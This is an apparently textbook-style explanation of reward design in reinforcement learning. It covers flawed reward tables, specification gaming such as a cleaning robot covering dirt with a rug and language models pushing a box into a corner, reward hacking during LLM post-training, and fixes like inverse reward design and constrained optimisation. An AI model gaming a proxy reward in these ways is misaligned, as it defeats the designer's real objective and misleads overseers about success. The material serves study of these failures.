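Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this table is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water and drinks at every step is always hungry but never thirsty, so it collects 0.3 per step. An agent that follows the intended policy turns back whenever it becomes thirsty on the way to the food. From one drink to the next, it spends its time as shown below.

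| State | P25's reward | Steps, food 3 moves from water | Steps, food 9 moves from water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 2.98 | 6.74 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 | 3.44 | 6.51 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 6.56 | 3.49 |
| Total steps | – | 13.71 | 17.13 |
| Average reward per step | – | 0.32 | −0.08 |

In the closest layout of the 4×4 grid, with three moves between food and water, the intended policy earns an average reward of 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 from drinking forever. With four moves between them, its average falls to 0.22, and drinking forever is better. With nine, the agent spends so many steps walking while thirsty that its average reward is negative, and drinking forever is far better.

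P23's table, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has the same flaw in a milder form. Drinking forever earns 0.5 per step, while the intended policy averages 0.62 in the closest layout and 0.39 in the furthest. This matches the test results, where the table was valid for neighbouring corners but not opposite ones. The table gives a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which P23 had said "is not the way to go".

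P25 overlooked that the agent can stay in the "hungry only" state indefinitely, so even a modest reward there adds up. The order of the four states was not the problem, because the table [−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0] keeps the same order and under it the intended policy beats constant drinking in both layouts. Only about 30% of participants mentioned rewards accumulating or how often the agent would visit a state. Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the invalid tables, and they note that Knox and Stone had earlier found the same short-sighted approach in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

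The evidence comes from one grid and one-hour sessions with mostly student participants. An engineer with weeks to work on the table might notice that the agent never eats. On the other hand, Hungry Thirsty has only four entries and an exact performance measure, while most real tasks have more entries and no agreed measure.

### Reward design in published driving research

Booth's participants worked on a toy problem for a small fee, whereas Knox and colleagues reviewed finished work, in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They judged that 13 used shaping and that two more arguably did. The shaping rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, for example, or to avoid changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

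Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied most closely. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or mentioned any guarantee that the optimal policy would stay the same, such as the one potential-based shaping provides. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of them reported that its car did not follow the best line, partly because it always tried to return to the middle of the track, which its reward encouraged.

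Knox and colleagues also asked how the rewards were designed. All eight teams that described their process had chosen a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

The review is organised around eight sanity checks, which a designer can apply to any reward table. The examples here are for grids.

| Problem to look for | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The robot gets +0.5 for charging, although only its arrival matters. |
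| Wrong order of outcomes | Without discounting, shuttling at the charger forever returns more than reaching the goal. |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Saving two steps justifies a 2% chance of slipping into the forbidden cell. |
| A loophole the agent can learn | A trained robot makes a charging stop that raises its undiscounted return from 9.7 to 10.1. |
| A missing attribute | The owner wants a quiet robot, but no entry depends on noise. |
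| A redundant attribute | A step penalty and a separate penalty for late arrival both count time. |
| Tuning by trial and error | The designer raises the goal reward until Q-learning finds the goal. |
| An incomplete description | The table gives −10 for a hazard but leaves open whether the run ends there. |

A table that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning to look more closely. The check on risk uses the indifference points described earlier. A designer can do the checks on outcomes and risk before training anything, because they need only a few hypothetical runs.

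To check for loopholes, the designer can compare returns, as described earlier for telling a bad table from incomplete learning. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the unwanted run with a copy changed just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour.

Redundant attributes are harder to spot. In driving, a designer who penalizes both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. The designer can't simply drop either penalty, because collisions also hurt people and rough driving also wears out parts. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to objects and damage to the car, then dropping the penalty for damage to the car.

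The final check is whether a paper fully describes its reward function, its discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. Of the ten papers studied closely, only one did. Without these details, nobody can calculate what the rewards add up to. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers who leave them out have often not thought them through, though they haven't tested this.

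Several of the review's judgements are subjective, especially those about what counts as shaping and which attributes a driving reward should have. It also covers only one field. Its strongest findings, such as the comparison of crashing with staying parked, are based on arithmetic.

### Are goals easier to state than rewards?

If experts struggle to write reward tables, people without training might do better stating what they want in another way. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared reward tables with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the desk". They expected goals to be easier.

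The participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, worked on three simulated tasks: a robot that carries a suitcase, an arm that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that has to charge its battery and deliver a passenger. In the specification study, each person watched a video of the desired behaviour and then described it as both a goal and a reward. They specified the goal by ticking facts, and the reward by filling in a grid of points for taking an action while a particular fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. In the prediction study, other participants saw a finished goal or reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos.

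| Study | Participants | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Specification, with videos that mark when a fact stops being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specification, with points for facts only, suitcase task | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Prediction | 15 | 93% | 91% |

In the first study, people did much better with rewards than with goals. When specifying goals, they usually went wrong by including facts that were true only partway through the task. Someone who had seen the robot carry the suitcase and put it down might list both "holding the suitcase" and the suitcase's final position, which can't be true at the same time. Rewarding an intermediate step did less harm. The difference nearly disappeared once the videos showed clearly when facts stopped being true.

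Participants still disliked writing rewards. It took them about 80% longer than writing goals, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. 87% found goals easier to specify.

The untrained people wrote correct rewards about as often as the experts wrote valid Hungry Thirsty tables, but they had much more forgiving tasks. As Rani and colleagues point out, every action had a deterministic outcome and the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so the mistake that ruined P25's table could not do the same damage. A reward also had to produce the right behaviour in only one situation, while a Hungry Thirsty table had to work in every layout. The study gives good reason to doubt that goals are always easier to get right, but it provides little evidence about tables in which rewards can accumulate.

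### When watching the agent justifies a change

Trial and error is defensible because nobody can foresee everything a robot might do, and designers often discover what the table left out by watching the robot. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suggest that trial and error may be the reason, since a designer who saw one would have changed the reward.

In two cases, they accept changes to a reward made after watching the agent. In the first, the designer is tuning a shaping reward that is separate from the true one. Shaping is part of the training method, so it is fine to adjust it to the algorithm. In the second, the agent's behaviour leads the designer to rethink what the task is, and the designer edits the table only to match this new understanding.

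Suppose a robot in the nine-cell grid wakes a sleeping dog on its route. If the designer hadn't considered the dog and now decides that waking it matters, adding a penalty makes the table a better statement of the objective. Suppose instead that the robot hasn't found the goal after 500 episodes, and the designer raises the goal reward from +10 to +50 to compensate for slow learning. The designer's view of the task hasn't changed, but the new reward changes how much risk the robot should take to reach the goal.

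In the survey by Booth and colleagues, seven of the 24 practitioners said they had changed a reward function to close a loophole, and 13 said they had changed one because the agent had stopped improving. Eleven had responded to a lack of improvement by changing the algorithm or its settings, which does not change the objective. Respondents could give more than one answer.

Overfitting does no harm if only the trained robot matters and the algorithm, its settings and the building stay the same, but these seldom do. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which already means using the table under untested conditions. In research, overfitting also makes comparisons unfair. If someone tunes a table with one algorithm and then uses it to test another, the second algorithm is at a disadvantage. Similarly, when researchers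 remove a component from an algorithm to see whether it helps, the version without it is at a disadvantage because the table was tuned with the component in place.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward tables, one that states the task and one that is tuned as part of the training method. In Hungry Thirsty, the task table would stay fixed at [0, 0, 1, 1], while the designer could change the training table freely and judge every version by the task table. Knox advises plotting both the return with shaping and the true return during training. If the return with shaping keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect the shaping reward at the expense of the task.

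#### Tuning against a ranking of runs

Designers can also test a table without training an agent, by checking whether it ranks example runs as an expert does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned this check into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of outcomes that the expert and the table put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. For example, Knox's driving rewards order five of the six pairs formed by a success, a parked car, a crash and a gamble between success and crash as people do, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

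The researchers tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two Hungry Thirsty tables, taken or adapted from those that Booth's participants had written. The better table was the one whose trained agents spent more steps without hunger, averaged over three algorithms and many settings. When the practitioners saw only the reward numbers, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also saw each table's score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The researchers computed the score from a ranking of 12 runs that they had generated from the true performance measure, so the 93% result assumes an expert who ranks runs without error.

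Choosing between two tables is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags, without training an agent during the session. A person had already watched pairs of landings and marked the better one in each. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to example landings. Six also saw an alignment score, updated after every change, that measured how well those returns agreed with the person's judgments.

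Agents trained with the final weights from the group that had the score landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it. With five or six people in each group, the standard errors are close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning remained slow even with the score, averaging 44 revisions compared with 50 without it.

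## When the table leaves something out or scores the wrong thing

P25's Hungry Thirsty table had the right entries, so better numbers would have fixed it. But if a table has no entry for an outcome that matters, or if it scores a measurement that the robot can raise without doing the task, it may lead to the wrong behaviour whatever numbers its entries have.

### A missing entry: the box in the corner

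*AI Safety Gridworlds*, the source of the boat race, also includes a small grid where a box stands between the robot and the goal. The robot pushes the box by walking into it. Leike and colleagues give +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step, with no discounting. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still be moved back. A true score, hidden from the robot, subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner.

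| Route | Steps | Visible score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 5 | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box to the right | 7 | 43 | 43 |

Changing the values of the two visible entries doesn't fix this. With a goal reward of G and a step penalty of c, the routes return G − 5c and G − 7c, so the short route is better by 2c for any G. Discounting also favours the short route. Without discounting, the routes tie if there is no step penalty, and if the step reward is positive, the robot does best by delaying its arrival until the last of its 100 steps.

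The designer can fix this easily by adding a penalty for a box in the corner. Any penalty above 2 makes the longer route better, so the designer doesn't need to know that the true figure is 10. However, this works only if the designer thinks of the box, and a real room also contains vases, furniture and people. Leike and colleagues consider listing every such constraint laborious and brittle. They discuss general penalties instead, such as one for any difference between the room as it is and as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. That can backfire, because the robot may finish the task and then undo its own work to remove the difference. A penalty for irreversible changes would cover the box without a separate entry for it.

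Gallego gave the same grid to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Over three rounds, the models planned routes, received the results and wrote new instructions for themselves. When they received only the visible reward, both ended with a median of 45 on the visible score and 35 on the true one. One set of instructions included "Never move away from the goal's direction." When they also received a warning for each dangerous step, both models found the longer route and scored 43 on both measures. The warning is only a yes or no for each step, but whoever gives it has to recognise a dangerous push.

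### A mistaken entry: hiding dirt from a sensor

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) trains a simulated cleaning robot on a reward that measures the wrong thing. The 5×5 grid has four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so picking up dirt and covering it each raise the reward by 1, while delivering it adds nothing.

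Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A robot that covered all the dirt reached the highest possible sensor score, 24, and delivered nothing. A robot that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and delivered 3.6 units. With the scores this close, discounting favours covering the dirt with the rug, because every trip to the bin delays the next +1. Multiplying the sensor reward by any positive number doesn't change which policy has the higher return.

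The robot trained on the sensor reward delivered nothing and covered two cells. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering and 1 for any dirt the robot is still carrying when the run ends, and subtracted twice this cost from the reward:

| What happens to a unit of dirt | Sensor reward | True reward | Cost | Sensor reward − 2 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
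| Robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot picks it up but never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, and so over every run, the sensor reward equals the true reward plus the cost. Subtracting a penalty of λ times the cost therefore gives the true reward when λ = 1. With this penalty, the robot earns 1 − λ for each cell it covers. Without discounting, any λ above 1 makes covering worse than leaving the dirt alone. If λ is below 1, a robot without enough time to reach the bin still gains by covering.

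| Training | Final sensor score | Units delivered | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor reward with the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

Besides the penalty, the second robot had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot drifted back towards delivering nothing. So the penalty made delivery the best policy, but the robot seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn it. Both robots used a small neural network instead of a Q-table, and Osei trained and tested them on a single layout.

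Some of the details are inconsistent. A grid with four dirty cells and a bin starts at a sensor score of 20, so covering two cells should give 22, not 23. Osei also says that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but reports a total cost of 1 with no covering, which means it was still carrying a unit at the end. Discounting may have contributed, because at γ = 0.95 a penalty of 2 that comes 14 or more steps after the pickup counts for less than the 1 the robot gained by picking the dirt up. The network's input also omits the time, so the robot can't detect when a run is about to end.

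The bigger limitation is that Osei had to know both tricks to write the penalty and had to set its size by hand. Anyone who can measure how much the sensor reward exceeds the true reward can subtract that amount and get the true reward directly. As Osei points out, the exact identity also depends on each unit of dirt having only one possible outcome.

Hand-weighted sums cause similar trouble in language-model training, where the reward often adds up points for several properties of an answer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and four other properties, such as tidy formatting, earn 0.3 each. A wrong answer with all four earns 1.2, more than a correct answer with none. Raising the points for correctness would fix the ranking, but a model that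 can't yet answer the question could still gain reward only from the other four. Verma's remedy is to gate the reward on correctness, so that the other properties count for little unless the answer is right. Dropping those properties worked badly for Verma's search agent. Training on answer accuracy alone collapsed, while training on the combined reward did not, and without rewards for good behaviour the agent made far too many search calls.

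### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward an agent maximises a proxy for the true reward, and ask when raising the proxy could lower the true reward. They define two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the two functions rank in opposite orders:

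J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected return. The two routes past the box are such a pair, because the first has the higher visible score (45 versus 43) but the lower true score (35 versus 43).

Their own example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
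| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone beats the other two rooms only under the proxy |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen only under the proxy |

An omission is therefore harmless in this sense if the omitted things together matter less than any single thing the designer kept. The proxy can still be inadequate, as in the top row, where the robot can earn the full proxy reward and leave the kitchen dirty.

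The top-row proxy and the true reward become a hackable pair if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 under both functions. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The two functions therefore rank these robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If the set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable pair must either rank all the policies identically or include a function that gives every policy the same score. An open set is, roughly, a policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small changes in the action probabilities. The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

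J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. If two reward functions weight these counts in really different ways, some small change in the counts raises one weighted sum and lowers the other. An open set has room for small changes in every direction, so it contains a policy with the changed counts.

The theorem assumes a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and rewards depend only on the current step. It assumes nothing else about the transitions between states. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered, because both sets contain open sets.

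In a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as two of the policies have different visit counts. This covers a robot that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, because a finite grid has only finitely many such policies. But the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, not that the designer's table is one. In the box example, the visible reward is hackable even though the routes past the box need no randomness.

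The definition is also very strict. In the nine-cell grid with γ = 0.95, suppose the true reward for the forbidden cell is −10 and the designer writes −2. Both tables have the same optimal policy, so a robot that learns it does no harm. But crossing the forbidden cell returns −0.5 under the true table and 7.5 under the written one, while shuttling at the charger returns 3.55 under both. These two bad policies rank in opposite orders under the two tables, so the pair of tables counts as hackable. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

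*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition ignores disagreements between the proxy and the true reward over policies that nobody would use, but what counts as hacking depends on the choice of base policy. A policy with a true score of 35 is hacking if the base policy is a person taking the longer route past the box, but not if it is a robot that stands still for 100 steps and scores −100.

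### Treating the written table as evidence

If a designer never thought about lava, a table with no penalty for lava doesn't mean that lava is safe. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having the robot treat the written table as evidence about the true one, taking into account the environment where the designer expected to use the table.

In their example, the designer writes rewards for a map with dirt paths, grass and a target. The robot then has to work on a map that also contains lava. The method assumes that designers tend to write tables that produce good behaviour on the maps they have in mind. If w is a possible true table, its probability after the robot sees the written one is

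P(w | written table) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability that w is the true table, before the robot sees the written one. φ counts how often the robot meets each kind of terrain when it follows the written table on the training map, so w·φ is the return of that behaviour if w is the true table. β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing tables. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every table the designer could have written.

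Suppose the training map offers a path over six dirt cells and a shorter one over two dirt cells and two grass cells. The written table sends the robot over the dirt, and the only other table the designer could have written would send it over the grass. Take β = 1 and two equally likely candidates for the true table:

| Candidate | Return over dirt | Return over grass | Chance that the designer writes the dirt table |
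|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt −0.1, grass −1 | −0.6 | −2.2 | 83% |
| Dirt −0.1, grass −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 45% |

After seeing the written table, the robot gives the candidate that penalises grass a probability of 0.83/(0.83 + 0.45), or about 65%. Its beliefs about lava don't change. Neither path crosses lava, so a candidate with −10 for lava and one with +10 give the same returns and the same chances.

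The robot then has to plan with this uncertainty. Suppose it samples three tables that all score dirt at −0.1 but score lava at −10, 0 and +10. A shortcut over three dirt cells and one lava cell returns −0.3 on average, and a detour over seven dirt cells returns −0.7, so a robot that maximises the average walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot maximise the worst case instead. The worst case is −10.3 for the shortcut and −0.7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the plausible tables.

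Taking the worst case separately for each cell was much more reliable than taking it once for the whole route, because the whole-route method needs a single sampled table to contain the worst case for every terrain. The worst case also depends on what counts as zero, since rewards only have meaning relative to each other. Using the average terrain from the training map as the zero point worked best.

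#### What the tests showed

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often robots entered the lava. When the terrain could be identified directly, a cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while one that followed the table literally often did not. They also tested both robots with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, but the cautious one went to a target that both sensors recognised.

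In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, with no label for lava. The method still helped when the written reward used these numbers directly. Both the literal and the cautious robot did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot had to infer rewards for the raw numbers from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out where the written table gave no information.

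These tests used simulated designers, so they don't show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make. The formula also takes a lot of computation, because Z(w) requires a plan for every table the designer might have written. One approximation treats the written table as a set of β demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map.

The method requires only the table from the designer, but the robot also needs the training map, a model of how its moves work, and a set of candidate tables that includes something close to the true one. The robot learns only that the table gives no information about lava, not that lava is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, and suggest that it ask the designer in such cases.

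It also relies on the table working well in the environment the designer wrote it for. In Osei's grid the rug was there from the start, so the robot would take covering the dirt as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Correcting a table with comparisons

A designer who can see that a robot is behaving badly can supply information that the table lacks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction g for each transition:

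repaired reward = written reward + g

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, starting with g = 0.
2. Run this policy and a separate reference policy, such as an old controller, and pair up the runs.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit g again to all the answers so far.

The fit assumes that the person prefers run 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns under the repaired reward. Many corrections g would match the person's answers, so the fit adds two terms to narrow the choice. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, these terms keep g near zero for both runs. If it ranks the pair wrongly, they keep g near zero only for the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the rejected run's reward.

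A small example, modelled on one by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, shows why this helps. The robot makes one move, to one of four cells, and the reference policy always chooses B:

| Cell | Written reward | True reward | After one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Below 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The robot first goes to A, and the person prefers B. Lowering A's reward below B's makes the robot go to D, the best cell, after a single comparison. If the correction had raised B's reward above 10 instead, the robot would have copied the reference policy and never tried D.

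The example also shows how the method can get stuck. Suppose C is really worth 12. The robot goes to D, and the person prefers D to B. D already scores higher than B under the written reward, so the method makes no further correction and the robot never tries C. One version of the method adds exploration for such cases, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward it loses while learning. Their main experiments use the version without exploration. They prove that once this version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that the person's answers contain no errors and meet several other conditions.

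#### The tomato grid

One of the four test tasks adapts another grid by Leike and colleagues, in which a robot waters tomatoes. The true reward counts each of nine tomatoes once, on the robot's first visit. The written reward also counts visits to a sprinkler cell from which the tomatoes only look watered, so the robot goes there and stays. The reference policy visits only three tomatoes. Each round uses 361 comparisons between 100-step runs.

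After two rounds, the repaired reward led to much better policies than any of the alternatives. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced the failures of three of them:

- One method learned a whole reward from comparisons, without the written one. After 1,800 comparisons it was still rewarding the robot for being on a tomato cell, so the robot stayed on one, just as a robot parks on a charger that pays at every step.
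- Another learned a correction but compared only runs from the current policy. All of them headed for the sprinkler, so the method raised the reward of the tomatoes along the way and never found the ones in the top half of the grid.
- A third used the reference policy but left out the two extra terms. It gave high rewards to the cells that the reference policy visited, and the robot ignored the tomatoes on the other side.

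The other tasks were controlling traffic, giving insulin to a simulated patient and setting pandemic restrictions. In repeated runs, the method significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round on every task except traffic. No alternative significantly outperformed it after the first comparisons.

The repair works best when the written reward is too generous to bad behaviour, which is common in reward hacking. When the written reward instead penalised three of the nine tomatoes, the repair still came close to the best policy but needed more comparisons. It failed when a random reward replaced the written one. The reference policy mattered less, and even a random one gave similar results on most tasks.

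A simulated judge made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors. Performance fell when errors became frequent enough that a pair it had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time. Judging 361 pairs of runs is also a lot of work for a nine-tomato grid, and the pandemic task used 6,241 pairs per round. A designer who already knows that the sprinkler is the problem can remove its reward. The method is more useful when people can recognise a bad run but can't say which entry caused it.

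## Deriving the numbers from a stated objective

Repairing a reward table still starts from numbers that somebody guessed. Other methods start from a statement of what the designer wants and calculate the numbers from it. They differ in what the designer has to state and in what the result guarantees:

| Method | What the designer states | What else it requires | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered rewards | Which cells are bad, ordinary and good | Nothing about how moves work | No other policy is better at both reaching the goal and avoiding hazards |
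| Constraint | One quantity to maximise and a limit on another | Training runs or a model of the moves | The limit holds on average, if some policy meets it with room to spare |
| Linear program | Acceptable policies, or a ranking of policies or runs | An exact model of the moves when ranking policies | A table that fits the statement, or proof that none exists |
| Preference questions | Answers about pairs of hypothetical runs | A list of the outcomes that matter | Weights that agree with every answer |

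### Tiered rewards

In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) ask the designer only to sort the cells into classes, or tiers, from worst to best. Suppose there are hazards, ordinary cells and goals, and that hazards and goals both end the run. The rewards then have to satisfy

hazard < ordinary/(1 − γ) < goal

The middle term is the return from walking on ordinary cells forever. The goal has to be worth more than that, and a hazard has to be worth less.

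Policy A dominates policy B if, at every point in time, A is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have entered a hazard, and at some point A is strictly better on at least one of the two. A tiered table guarantees that no policy dominates the optimal one. Economists call a policy that no other dominates Pareto-optimal.

The formula for a distant goal explains why the rule works. With a step reward of −0.1 and γ = 0.95, walking on ordinary cells forever returns −2. A run that ends on move n with a final reward of R returns −2 + γⁿ⁻¹ × (R + 2). As n grows, this return falls for a goal worth +10 and rises for a hazard worth −10, so a policy that reaches goals sooner and hazards later always has a higher return. A dominated policy therefore can't be optimal.

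With a step reward of −1, walking forever returns −20, and a hazard worth −10 becomes an escape that the robot should take as soon as possible. The rule rejects that table:

| Goal | Ordinary cell | Hazard | γ | Ordinary/(1 − γ) | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −0.1 | −10 | 0.95 | −2 | Yes |
| +10 | −0.1 | −10 | 0.99 | −10 | No, the hazard equals the limit |
| +10 | −1 | −10 | 0.95 | −20 | No |
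| +10 | −1 | −25 | 0.95 | −20 | Yes |
| +1 | −0.04 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.8 | Yes |
| +1 | −0.04 | −1 | 0.97 | −1.33 | No |

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so a table that breaks it may still produce a sensible policy. But putting the entries in the right order is not enough. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,000 random tables for Russell and Norvig's grid, all with the lava worst and the goal best, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. One example gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary cells and 0 for the goal. At γ = 0.9, walking forever returns −9, which is worse than ending the episode in the lava for −1.

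The rule doesn't determine how much risk the robot should take. Suppose one route reaches the +10 goal in two moves but has a 10% chance of ending in the hazard on the second move instead. Another route takes ten moves and has no risk. Neither dominates, because the risky route is faster. With a step reward of −0.1 and γ = 0.95, the robot takes the risky route if the hazard is worth −10 and the safe one if it is worth −50. Both tables satisfy the rule, and the choice changes at a hazard value of about −30.

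#### More than three tiers

With more tiers, the goal's reward is 0 or slightly less, and each lower tier's reward must be less than the reward one tier up divided by (1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, each reward is more than 20 times as negative as the reward one tier up. The robot then moves to higher tiers as quickly as it can and avoids falling back.

This suits tasks in which progress is permanent, such as collecting numbered flags, but it fails for the charger in the nine-cell grid. Suppose a designer ranks the charging cell above ordinary cells and assigns 0 to the goal, −1 to the charging cell, −21 to ordinary cells and −421 to the forbidden cell. If the robot receives the reward of whatever cell it occupies, staying on the charger forever returns −20. Leaving for the goal returns about −41, because the robot must cross two ordinary cells. The robot therefore stays on the charger, even though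 the designer ranked the goal highest. Treating the charger as an ordinary cell solves the problem.

The numbers also grow quickly. For five tiers at γ = 0.99, Zhou and colleagues calculate rewards of 0, −5, −505, −50,505 and −5,050,505. After rescaling these to lie between −1 and 0, as neural networks often require, the top two tiers differ by less than a millionth. To avoid this, they used γ = 0.5 in their neural-network experiments.

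In the grid with numbered flags, Q-learning learned to reach the goal efficiently sooner with tiered rewards than with −1 per step and +1 for the goal. Learning was far slower when the tiers were used as a shaping potential and the Q-values started at zero. Because the potentials are negative, staying in the same tier earns a small positive shaping reward, which discourages exploration. Starting all Q-values very high narrowed the gap, but learning was still fastest with tiered rewards.

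More tiers usually sped up learning further, since each tier gives the agent more information about where the goal is. But in one neural-network task, using more than five tiers slowed learning, probably because rescaling made the upper tiers nearly identical.

### Stating a limit instead of a penalty

A designer who wants the robot to enter a forbidden zone in at most 1% of runs can state that limit directly. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the cost apart from the reward:

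maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return of policy π, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on J_C. If entering the zone has a cost of 1 and the robot enters at most once per run, J_C is the chance of entering and d is 0.01.

The usual method combines the two quantities in an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Here λ (lambda) is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning task in which each entry into the zone subtracts λ from the return. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) calls the multiplier "a penalty coefficient". A designer who writes −10 for the forbidden cell and −0.1 for an ordinary one has in effect guessed that λ is 9.9.

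#### A 1% limit

Suppose a robot can take three routes to a goal worth +10. Each ordinary cell gives −0.1, there is no discounting, and entering the zone doesn't change the length of the run.

| Route | Moves | Chance of entering the zone | Return before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5% | 9.6 |
| Middle | 13 | 1% | 8.8 |
| Long | 25 | 0% | 7.6 |

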